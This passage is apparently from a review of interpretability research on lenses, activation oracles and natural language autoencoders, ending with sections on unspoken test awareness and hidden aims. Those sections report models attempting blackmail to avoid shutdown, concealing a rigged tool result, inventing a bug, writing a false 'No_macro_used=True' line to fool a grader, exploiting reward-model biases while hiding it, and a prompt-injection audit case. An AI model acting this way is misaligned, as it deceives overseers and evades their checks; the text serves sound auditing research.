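Couplets gave a weaker result. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line, the largest model produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. The words before the rhyme often changed too, but with the edit still on, the model was about as likely to produce the new rhyme after its original words as after the changed ones. Only a small minority of couplets involved features for a specific upcoming word. Strengthening such features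 in ordinary prose sometimes produced whole phrases that led up to the word, such as "in the night".

Maar and colleagues concluded that planning is universal in the 23 open models they tested, with one to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the activations for lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another, and added the difference at the end of the first line. In the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2, this changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They then deleted the first line and the last word, and had the model fill in the ending. Every model completed the unedited lines with their original rhyme more often than chance. The models completed the edited lines with the new rhyme about as reliably.

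This test comes close to the inequality above, but the subject of the lines could also explain the result. Lines that end in "night" are often about darkness, so a second line on the same subject could suggest "light" without any planning. The averaged vector may encode the subject as well as the rhyme, and the chance level, which comes from other rhyme sounds, doesn't correct for this. A better comparison would use first lines on the same subject with different rhymes.

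The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. In all 23 models, steering towards a noun that needs "a" or "an" also shifted the choice of article, which matches the "accountant" result. The studies mainly disagree about whether models plan whole lines.

### Where open models keep the rhyme

A lens may decode the rhyme at the line break even if the model later gets it from somewhere else. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes to predict a couplet's final word before the model had written the second line. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, the probes worked much better at the line break than at the first word of the new line.

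Ma and Rui then replaced activations with those from a line with a different rhyme, such as "fear" instead of "fright". The table shows how often the second line used the new rhyme when they replaced the activations at every layer at one position.

| Model | Replaced at the last word of line one | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
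| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

So most of these models attend back to the rhyming word when the rhyme is needed. The rhyme can be decoded at the line break, but replacing it there has almost no effect. In Gemma-3-27B, however, five attention heads copy the rhyme information to the line break. Transferring only what those heads copied produced the new rhyme in 57% of cases, compared with 63% for transferring the whole vector at the best single layer. These percentages are imprecise because the test used only five pairs of lines. Ma and Rui counted only the final rhymes, so their results establish forward planning in Gemma-3-27B but not backward planning.

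Maar and colleagues likewise found that steering at the line break worked well only in Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-2-9B. In Gemma-2-9B, steering also changed words before the rhyme, such as from "enduring every trick" to "enduring sun and rain". Across four such couplets, two attention heads accounted for 59% to 93% of the measured change. This is the best evidence of backward planning from the line break in an open model, but it comes from very few lines.

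Jacopin tested models with at most 2.6 billion parameters and found no such effect. Injecting "around" at the line break in Gemma 2 2B made it the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, but didn't change the rhyme. One line read "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with the original poem. Replacing the whole vector at the line break produced the new rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the edit, a difference that chance could explain. Jacopin regards this as a limit on where the Claude result applies, not a refutation of it.

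A rhyme that can be decoded before its line is written should therefore count as a forecast, unless an edit at that position also changes the words leading up to the rhyme to fit a new one. The evidence for planning is strongest in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The Sonnet 4.5 example also supports planning, but the swap covered too many positions to show when the model chose its rhyme. Most open models seem to plan a word or short phrase ahead and produce the rhyme by looking back at earlier text.

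### English on the way to other languages

In 2024, Chris Wendler and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama 2, a family of models that Meta trained mostly on English. When the models did tasks in other languages, such as translating single words, the correct answer often appeared in English in the middle layers and in the required language only near the output. Wendler and colleagues suggested that the models represent concepts in a space shared between languages but closer to English than to the others. In 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues found that steering vectors worked better when they came from English text than from text in the language of the task.

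Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku in the same year supports the idea of shared concepts. The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" found with an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the correct language each time. The shared features still tended to promote English words more strongly than their translations.

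Hanna and Ameisen found a similar pattern in Spanish. To complete "El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es", a model must choose the masculine article "el" before it writes "pulpo" (octopus). The features for the planned noun responded to the English word, which has no grammatical gender, so the model must also use some information about the Spanish noun to choose the article. This experiment was less successful than the one with "a" and "an". Features may also look more English than they are if the text used to interpret them is mostly English.

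The result from Sonnet 4.5 goes further because it involves an intervention. Gurnee and colleagues asked in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), and the model answered 大 ("big"). The middle layers contained the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside 大. Swapping the directions for those two English words with the ones for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to 长 ("long"). They conclude that the model "thinks in English" in some sense. They also found the word "Chinese" in the readout and suggest that it represents the language to translate into. But it may not control the output language, since swapping "Spanish" for "French" didn't stop the model from continuing a passage in Spanish.

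### Rival explanations for the English words

The simplest alternative is that translations share a direction for their meaning, much as "France" and "Paris" might share one for Frenchness. Suppose each direction is the sum of a part for the meaning, m, and a part for the language, e for English or z for Chinese:

v_big = m_big + e and v_大 = m_big + z

v_long = m_long + e and v_长 = m_long + z

The swap from "big" to "long" then pushes the residual stream along

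v_long − v_big = m_long − m_big = v_长 − v_大

An English swap and a Chinese swap could then both change the answer to 长, even in a model that never uses English as a separate step. As with "France" and "Paris", the control is to make both swaps at the same layers, and here also with equal strength. If the English swap works at earlier layers than the Chinese one, or with a smaller edit, English has a role that shared meaning doesn't explain.

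English words may rank higher than Chinese ones because their vectors are longer, which shared meaning alone doesn't explain. A token's raw score depends on the length of its vector as well as on how closely the vector's direction matches the activation. Suppose "big" and 大 match equally well, but the vector for "big" is 20% longer and their scores are 12 and 10. After the softmax, "big" is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as 大. If training makes the vectors of frequent tokens longer, English will dominate the readout of a model trained mostly on English.

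Comparing cosine similarities removes the effect of length. Another option is to subtract each token's average score on unrelated prompts, as for filler tokens, and then divide by the standard deviation:

z_w = (s_w − mean(s_w)) / sd(s_w)

The division matters because scores from a longer direction vary more, so they reach the top of the list more often. A comparison with English control words of similar frequency and length would show how much of the advantage remains.

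A lens must also express every activation in tokens, even if the underlying concept isn't specific to any language. If the Chinese word needs two tokens and the English word needs one, the English word can appear in the list more easily. The fairest comparison uses concepts with single-token names in both languages, and the template lens can extend it to longer names.

The text used to fit the lens can also bias its output toward one language, so a preference for English is good evidence about the model only if it appears both when the lens is fitted on English text and when it is fitted on Chinese text.

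| Explanation | Control | Result that would favour English |
|---|---|---|
| Translations share directions | Equal swaps with English and Chinese directions | The English swap works earlier or at lower strength |
| English directions are longer, or their tokens more frequent | Cosines, standardised scores and matched English words | The English answer still ranks above the Chinese one |
| The vocabulary lacks the other word | Single-token names in both languages | English still appears first |
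| The lens was fitted on English | A second lens fitted on Chinese text | Both lenses find English |

Even if English passed all four controls, the model might be using meanings that lie close to English words. Ambiguous words could test this more directly. English "light" can describe a lamp or a small weight, but Chinese uses different words for the two. Researchers could collect activations for "light" in both senses and insert each into a prompt that asks for a Chinese translation. If the model works with the English word, both activations should lead to the same range of Chinese answers, but if it works with meanings, each answer should follow the sense of the original sentence.

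The Chinese example is good evidence that Sonnet 4.5 uses a representation of the answer's meaning, and that English directions can change this representation. It is weak evidence that English is a separate step on the way to Chinese, because Gurnee and colleagues don't report an equivalent swap with Chinese directions. For now, the evidence fits a model that has a shared representation with a bias towards English better than one that thinks in English and translates. Because "big" means the same as 大, finding it in the middle layers doesn't reveal a hidden thought.

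## Decoders that write sentences

When a lens applied at the end of a line of verse lists "rabbit" among its tokens, the list can't show whether the model is planning a rhyme or only associating carrots with rabbits. A text decoder, which is a language model that describes an activation in sentences, could write "the next line will probably end in 'rabbit'". If true, that would answer the question. But a language model can write such a sentence with very little information about the activation, so text decoders need stricter controls than lenses.

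### From Patchscopes to activation oracles

Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced the first of these decoders, Patchscopes, in 2024. It needs no training. It takes the vector of one token and inserts it into a second run, often of the same model, with a prompt such as "The name of the city is". The model then completes the sentence as if it had computed the vector itself. A later method, LatentQA, trains the decoder to answer questions about activations, using examples where an instruction to the original model determines the correct answer.

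Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, widened this training. An activation oracle is a lightly fine-tuned copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a question and a placeholder token, and after the second layer the activation h enters the residual stream r at the placeholder:

r → r + ‖r‖ · h/‖h‖

The oracle learns to answer questions and to predict the tokens just before or after the activation. The prediction task directly rewards it for restating the prompt and forecasting the output. Karvonen and colleagues found that oracles match or beat the best existing interpretability methods on auditing benchmarks, but *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) criticises both the question data and the token-prediction task.

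### How a natural language autoencoder works

An oracle can also take a hint from the question. If a researcher asks whether the model represents its user as Russian, "yes" is an easy guess. The natural language autoencoder, or NLA, gets no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation in place of a token in a fixed prompt and writes a description z, made up of four or five short passages. The reconstructor, a copy cut off at the layer under study, reads only z and produces a vector AR(z). Each training step has five parts:

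1. Collect activations from a batch of ordinary text.
2. Have the verbalizer write several descriptions of each activation.
3. Have the reconstructor turn each description back into a vector, and measure the error ‖h − AR(z)‖².
4. Use reinforcement learning to make the verbalizer's low-error descriptions more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from its initial style.
5. Adjust the reconstructor by ordinary regression so that its vectors come closer to the originals.

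The usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − E‖h − AR(z)‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. It is 0 for a reconstructor that always outputs the average and 1 for a perfect one. The NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The verbalizer writes nonsense without preparation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise snippets of text and trained both copies on the summaries. This training alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. They instructed Opus to list the features a language model would use to predict what comes next, and to make the last item cover the end of the snippet and its immediate constraints. The verbalizer therefore learns to write about upcoming text before the main training begins.

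### What a good reconstruction guarantees

A high FVE shows that the descriptions contain enough information for this particular reconstructor to tell activations apart, but the descriptions could still be false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes this distinction between identifying an activation and explaining what it does.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, gives a short proof. Let σ be any one-to-one relabelling of texts, such as one that exchanges "spider" and "oxygen" everywhere. If the verbalizer applies σ and the reconstructor undoes it, then

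(AR ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ AV) = AR ∘ AV

where AV is the verbalizer. Every reconstruction score stays the same, although the descriptions are now false.

Training doesn't necessarily produce such a code, but it doesn't reliably produce true statements either. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* trained an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B starting from implausible summaries. After training, 99.3% of its statements were still implausible, yet its FVE was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a standard NLA. Only 7.6% of the standard NLA's statements were judged plausible.

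The Claude NLAs did better on a test for hidden codes. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor must rely mostly on their ordinary meaning. However, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found hidden codes in verbalizers and reconstructors trained together on synthetic data, where the true content was known.

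A description with an FVE of 0.7 could also miss a hidden step, because it leaves 30% of the variance unexplained. The lens directions that two-hop reasoning relies on in Sonnet 4.5 account for much less variance than that.

### Why descriptions favour the next words

Suppose, with invented numbers, that subtracting the average from an activation leaves four orthogonal parts. The topic accounts for 50% of the squared length, the upcoming words for 30%, an intermediate reasoning step for 5% and everything else for 15%. If naming a part lets the reconstructor restore it exactly, naming the upcoming words reduces the squared error six times as much as naming the step. A verbalizer with limited space will therefore learn to prioritize the upcoming words over the step.

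Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, had Qwen3-8B answer maths problems without written reasoning and checked whether the autoencoder's descriptions named a plausible solution technique. The descriptions got better at this early in training and then worse, while reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that naming the technique may not help the reconstructor enough.

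Much of a good reconstruction score can come from restating the prompt. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. An NLA that received the activations at those 12 positions reached about 0.8, and its descriptions quoted an average of 11 consecutive tokens of the text, compared with about three for the standard NLA.

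Rank filters can't remove information about upcoming output from a decoder's sentences. With a lens, every vocabulary token has one rank in the readout and another in the output, but a whole sentence has no rank in either. A sentence can also describe an upcoming word without using it, such as "a small animal that rhymes with 'grab it'" for "rabbit".

A language model acting as judge is the closest substitute. Bazzani and Mossing used one in training to compare each description with the preceding text and four sampled continuations, and to reward accurate claims. As a filter, the same judge could discard every claim that the text or a continuation supports. But if a description contained twelve claims about the prompt, four about upcoming words, three invented claims and one about a real hidden step, the filter would leave four claims, three of them false.

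### Invented details

The descriptions often contain invented details. At the line break of the carrot couplet, descriptions of Opus 4.6's activation referred to an earlier line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", which wasn't in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Haiku 4.5 extract checkable claims from descriptions and compare them with the source text. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) reports that unsupported details increase with training in open models.

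Most of the false claims were related to the text's topic. For a text about Korean historical records, a description named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims were more often true when they were about themes rather than names or quotations, and when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim usually hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for verifying individual claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading descriptions for their themes.

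That advice comes from claims about the source text and may not hold for claims about the model's reasoning. A theme is also the easiest thing for a decoder to guess from a few words of the prompt.

When Bazzani and Mossing rewarded accuracy throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Rewarding it only in a short final phase reduced false claims without making the descriptions much vaguer. But their judge ignored claims about the model's inner state because it couldn't check them, so this training doesn't directly reward accuracy in the claims that matter most for hidden reasoning.

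### A decoder that sees only the text

The most basic control gives a language model the prompt without the activation and asks it the same question. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, applied this control to six sets of factual questions, such as what a country's currency is, that earlier work had used to evaluate decoders. The table shows average accuracy.

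| What the model received | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the text | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Activations, LatentQA training | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Activations, Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |

So these benchmarks can't show that a decoder reveals anything beyond the input. Li and colleagues also trained a model to recover the prompt from the activations, then had an ordinary language model answer from the recovered text. This method matched the LatentQA decoder on most of the question sets. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), a decoder that first learned only to restore the source text and was then tuned further outscored the LatentQA decoder by 0.638 to 0.516.

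To separate the decoder's knowledge from the target model's, Li and colleagues taught facts about made-up people to a target model but not to the decoders. Both decoders scored zero on all six attributes. This may be partly because the activations contained little of this information, since in a related experiment a linear probe did only about as well as the LatentQA decoder. The reverse test, in which only the decoder had learned the facts, gives clearer evidence. The LatentQA decoder still gave the "correct" answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so luck explains some of these answers, but the rest must have come from the decoder's own knowledge.

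Later studies have had mixed results on the question in that paper's title. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen guessed better from NLA descriptions than from the text. The activations therefore contain information that Qwen doesn't readily report. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the text contained the information too. A fairer baseline would be a copy of Qwen given the text and the same training in writing descriptions.

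Stronger evidence comes from models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used twelve such models. The verbalizers came from the original models and had never learned the secrets, yet their descriptions stated the word at 14% to 27% of positions. The verbalizers could have inferred the word from the hints, but in similar models Bazzani and Mossing found it most often at the start of the model's turn, before the model had written a hint in that reply. I think this is the best evidence that a description can contain something found in neither the prompt nor the output, although the word could still have come from a forecast of the hints.

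Other comparisons are less favourable. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, an oracle predicted the next token within written reasoning only slightly better than a language model that saw the same input tokens (F1 scores of 0.38 and 0.30). It was better at recovering the previous token, where its lead was also larger (0.45 to 0.20). Just before a model answered A or B, the same oracle predicted the answer barely better than chance (AUROC of 0.55). Bazzani and Mossing also cite a 2026 study by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, *Would This Change Your Answer?*, in which NLAs gave no improvement over the transcript alone for predicting whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour.

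### Swapped activations

A decoder might produce a description that would suit almost any prompt on a given topic. To detect this, researchers can replace the activation with one from another prompt and leave the rest of the test unchanged. Gong and colleagues use such swaps to check whether their ranking of candidate phrases depends on the activation.

Denamganaï built the swap into the score. A judge model reads the description of an activation and has to pick out a true account of the conversation from a list that also contains up to eight altered versions, each with one or two false claims. The test then runs again with the description from a different conversation. If A is the share of altered versions that the true account beats, and A₀ is that share with the wrong description, the gain is

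(A − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

For Qwen2.5-7B, A was 0.615, but the gain was only 12% because the wrong description already gave 0.563. The wrong description scored above the 0.5 expected by chance because the wording of the accounts contains clues.

| What the judge read | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| The NLA's description | 12% | 26% |
| An activation oracle's answer | Not tested | 19% |
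| Top 30 tokens of the logit lens | At most 7% | At most 7% |

The NLA descriptions were much better at identifying the right conversation than at distinguishing true details from false ones. This is consistent with the training objective, which doesn't require a description to rule out a similar but false alternative. The oracle was tested at a layer outside its training and received only the request "Describe this text", so a more specific question might have improved its results.

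Every claim in this test can be judged true or false from the conversation alone, so no decoder's description could have been more accurate than the judge that read the conversation. A decoder can add information only about the model's own processing.

### Same output, different process

Denamganaï used multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion. In some prompts, the hint changed the model's answer. In others, it pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway. Both kinds of transcript contain a hint for one letter followed by that letter, so telling them apart requires a separate run without the hint.

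A linear probe could detect the hint's influence in the activation just before the answer, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges that read them gained at most 8%. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) similarly found that a probe could detect a concept inside fine-tuned oracles that didn't report it. As with a lens, a concept's absence from a description is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

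Using the spider and oxygen prompts, which both lead to "8", would match the earlier fixed-output control more closely. A judge would match each description to a prompt without knowing which prompt produced it. The comparison should include the prompt about the animal that gets caught in webs, so that the judge can't rely on words like "webs". Researchers could also give the verbalizer the difference between the two activations, which removes much of the shared content about the output. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies NLAs to such differences, but to study word analogies and changes between versions of a model.

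### Editing the description

Because an NLA can turn text back into a vector, a researcher can edit a description and test the change on the model. At the line break after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They then computed

Δ = AR(edited description) − AR(original description)

and added α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖ to Opus 4.6's residual stream h at that one token, where α sets the strength. With α at 0.5 or more, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One line read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The steering worked about half the time and sometimes produced odd text. Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, though it did work on Haiku 3.5.

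The edit contains the word "mouse", so it may just make that word more likely, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. A second experiment avoids this problem. They asked Opus for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus usually gave an even number. They then changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description, an edit that contained neither an odd number nor the word "odd". The resulting vector made odd answers much more common and worked better than a random vector.

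Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited state affects the choice but question whether it is a belief about the reward. The model might respond to the vector as it would if told in a prompt that even numbers are penalised. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also note that the behaviour is brittle and doesn't seem to replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

Both experiments also leave open whether the original description was accurate. The reconstructor may turn "mouse" into a useful steering direction whatever text surrounds it. Both experiments lack a control that makes the same edit in a description of an unrelated activation, or in an ordinary sentence. If that edit steers the model equally well, the experiments show that the reconstructor can produce directions that steer the model, but not that the verbalizer described the original activation correctly.

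### Agreement with another method

An independent method can check the description. In one case, Opus 4.6 had to use a tool to solve a sum whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on it. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributes to an output, also showed that features for "ends with 91" were active at the original problem and influenced the answer more than the tool's result did.

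Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared descriptions with sparse autoencoder features, which are directions that a separate network learns from a model's activations. They found strong agreement, but the features were usually broader than the claims. A feature for Korean history, for example, would support a description that names the wrong chronicle. The autoencoder also takes the same activation as input, so agreement doesn't rule out that both reflect the model's upcoming output. Nobody can observe the model's beliefs directly, so their evidence on whether Opus silently recognises tests relies on comparisons between conditions.

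The most useful confirmation came from the model's training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer began. Those references could have reflected only the upcoming output, but the descriptions also suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language. These examples support that explanation of the behaviour even if many details in the descriptions were invented.

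## Unspoken awareness of testing and concealed aims

Researchers could check a possible explanation from text decoders for why Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian against its training data. They have no similar record for checking whether a model believes it is being tested or has a concealed aim. Auditors care most about claims about test awareness and concealed aims, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use.

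Developers usually measure whether a model recognises tests by searching its written reasoning for remarks about being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* gives an example of how this can mislead. When the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Opus 4.6 about interactions afterwards, the model identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it raised the subject unprompted in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. A drop in such remarks can therefore mean that a model recognises fewer tests, or that it says less about the ones it recognises.

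### "Fake" and "fictional" in the blackmail evaluation

In one safety test, a model working as an email assistant reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens while Sonnet 4.5 read the emails. Early in the prompt, the readout contained "fake" and "fictional". It contained "leverage" and "scandal" at the emails about the affair, "threat" and "survival" at the shutdown notice, and "threatening", "murder" and "solution" just before the model's reply.

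Anyone summarising these emails might use "leverage" or "threat", so those words are poor evidence of a plan. Sonnet 4.5 didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 responses.

"Fake" and "fictional" are more interesting, but they fail the first condition for a hidden thought because the model usually goes on to say the same thing. Its written reasoning stated that the scenario was a test in 71% of responses, so the two words may simply reflect that upcoming statement. The other 29% aren't evidence of a hidden thought either. The model answered each of six prompts 30 times, and its activations on a prompt are the same whichever answer follows, so the same "fake" precedes responses that mention a test and responses that don't.

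"Fictional" could also describe the genre, since emails about an affair and a shutdown read like a story. However, another finding suggests that the model represents whether content is fabricated. Gurnee and colleagues examined a sparse autoencoder feature that responds to technical passages on subjects such as neutron capture and the Hubble constant. Its J-lens readout is "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious", which fits because the feature fires on hoaxes and April Fools' papers. It also fires on the blackmail prompt, most strongly on the artificial-looking boilerplate in the emails. When they suppressed the feature, the number of responses that called the scenario a test fell from 28 to 10 out of 50.

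### Whether suppression only blocks a word

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the lens directions for 28 tokens related to testing, including "fake", "scenario" and "benchmark", at every position throughout the middle band. The share of responses that mentioned a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. If the edit had no effect and the responses were independent, the chance of all 13 attempts falling among the edited responses would be about one in 10,000.

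They chose the 28 tokens from those that reached the top 20 in some cell of the same six prompts. Choosing tokens this way weakens the claim that the words are unusually prominent, but it doesn't explain a change in behaviour. A more serious gap is that they compared the edited model only with the unedited one. Removing 28 unrelated directions of equal size would show whether any disturbance this large makes the model more likely to blackmail.

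Nanda raises a different objection, that removing the direction for a word makes the model less likely to say it. The model writes out its reasoning before it acts, and this text affects what it does next. Without the sentence "this is a test", it may be more likely to continue towards blackmail. The edit could therefore change behaviour by blocking a word, even if the model had not silently recognised a test. Nanda thinks deleting the tokens for such words from the output vocabulary might also greatly reduce the number of responses that mention a test.

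Nanda still expects some real effect, because the unedited model never attempted blackmail even when it didn't mention a test. The published percentages allow a rough check. About 52 of the 180 unedited responses didn't mention a test, compared with about 175 of the edited ones. If only the written words mattered, both groups should have the same rate of blackmail, which is at most 13/175, or 7.4%, in the edited group. That predicts about four attempts among the 52, and the probability of seeing none is

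(1 − 0.074)^52 ≈ 0.02

So the blocked words probably aren't the whole explanation. But the 52 responses may come mostly from prompts that rarely lead to blackmail, and the edit may have disturbed the model in other ways.

A better experiment would give the edited and unedited models identical written reasoning that never mentions a test, then compare how likely each is to send the blackmail email. Any difference could not come from a sentence missing from the reasoning. Researchers could also ban the 28 tokens from the output without changing the middle layers. If blackmail rose as much as it did with the edit, Nanda's explanation would be enough to account for the increase.

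In most edited responses, the model still refused on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. Its good behaviour in this test therefore doesn't depend only on recognising that it is a test.

### A suspected prompt injection and other audit cases

A prompt injection is text planted to manipulate a model that reads it. In one audit, an agent playing the user told Opus 4.5 to search for whatever it was curious about. The model looked up interpretability research, and the agent returned invented results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models. Opus 4.5 ignored them and reported invented research progress instead. The J-lens readout inside the false results contained "fake", "injection", "prompt" and "fraud".

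This case meets the first two conditions better. The model's reply doesn't mention an injection, and Nanda, after reading the transcript, would not have thought of that explanation without the readout. Nanda considers this strong support for the J-lens as a source of hypotheses. But one reader is a limited control, and asking several language models to explain the reply from the transcript alone would be better.

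Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model left out the results because it had recognised an injection, but they don't report an intervention for this case. The model might have ignored the results because it thought they were false, whatever their source. Suppressing "injection" and "prompt" while leaving "fake" in place would help separate the two explanations. When the user asked whether the model had seen the results, the readout changed to "honest", "transparency" and "disclosure", which could easily reflect an apology the model was about to write.

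The audit of Opus 4.6 has similar problems. The model failed to find a bug in some code and decided to invent one. "Fake" appeared at the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception. But the model then wrote at length about whether to go through with the plan, so "fake" may have been a prediction of that passage. In the rigged calculator case, "hiding" appeared before the tool had returned its wrong answer. Gurnee and colleagues attribute this to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private.

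Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case from another model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model was told not to use macros but used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True". NLA descriptions presented this as a trick to mislead a grader. Anyone who saw the false line might suspect the same, so the descriptions add little unless they also predict something the transcript doesn't reveal.

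### Models trained to hide an aim

Some researchers train a model to have a hidden aim so that they know what an auditing tool should find. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained one to believe that reward models, which score answers during training, have particular biases, such as giving recipes higher scores if they include chocolate. The model learned to exploit these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

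Gurnee and colleagues read the trained model's middle layers at the start of each response and checked whether "reward" or "bias" was in the top 25. The words appeared even on prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?", where neither the prompt nor the answer explains "reward". They never appeared in a baseline model without the hidden aim, and the logit lens didn't find them in the trained model. The fixed position and the baseline also make chance an unlikely explanation, although the researchers knew which words to look for.

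It is less clear that "reward" represents an aim. Nanda is very impressed by the result but suspects that this kind of training makes a model think about its narrow subject all the time. A suitable control would be a model that had read about the biases but never learned to exploit them.

Gurnee and colleagues have such a control for another model, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained to cheat on coding tasks. They counted words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" in the readout on 40 ordinary coding requests. The words were already common after the model was trained on synthetic documents about cheating, before any reinforcement learning. Training on coding tasks made them more common, and later safety training made them less common. So the words partly reflect the content of the documents. The increase during coding training is better evidence about the model's disposition, because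 the model began to cheat during that training.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a Haiku 3.5 version of the model that exploits reward models. Their NLA's descriptions mentioned known biases of reward models and sometimes named the fictional Oxford study from which the model had learned about those biases. Auditing agents that used the NLA could find the cause of the model's behaviour without seeing its training data.

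But the NLA began as a copy of the trained model, so the decoder had its own knowledge of the study. The experiments with secret words such as "moon" avoid this problem because their decoders had never learned the secrets. The layer also mattered, since an NLA trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

### What autoencoders find in Opus 4.6

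In one blackmail transcript, Opus 4.6 refused without mentioning a test, but an NLA description included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". To measure unspoken awareness of testing, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response, generated a description for each, and had a language model judge whether it expressed awareness of an evaluation. They flagged a transcript if even one description was judged to do so.

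This rule flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model's output never mentioned being tested. The rule also flagged two of 50 transcripts of real coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

The rule gives each transcript 50 chances of a false alarm. If the judge wrongly flagged one description in 500, and the errors were independent, it would flag about 10% of transcripts. The coding sessions went through the same procedure, so they provide a fair baseline, but two flagged sessions out of 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%. An evaluation with a flag rate only slightly above 5% therefore can't be distinguished from ordinary use.

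Many of the flagged descriptions could come from the text the model was reading. The judge counted "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" as awareness of testing, but not "Indian chemistry exam format". GPQA is a well-known set of science questions, and a decoder that has learned about it could name it after detecting a hard multiple-choice question, even if the model had not inferred that it was being tested.

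Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measurement changed when the model's suspicion should change. It rose when they added a direction for "undergoing testing" to the model's activations and fell when they subtracted it. When they rewrote prompts to resemble real requests, it fell or stayed the same in all 11 evaluations. One would expect these results if the NLA detects awareness, but also if it detects test-like content, because adding the direction inserts such content into the activations and rewriting the prompts removes it from the text.

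In the blackmail evaluation, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which the model openly mentioned a test. Random sampling often missed the relevant passage, but even the descriptions of tokens next to an open statement of suspicion didn't include that suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the measurement only to compare groups of transcripts, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is in a test.

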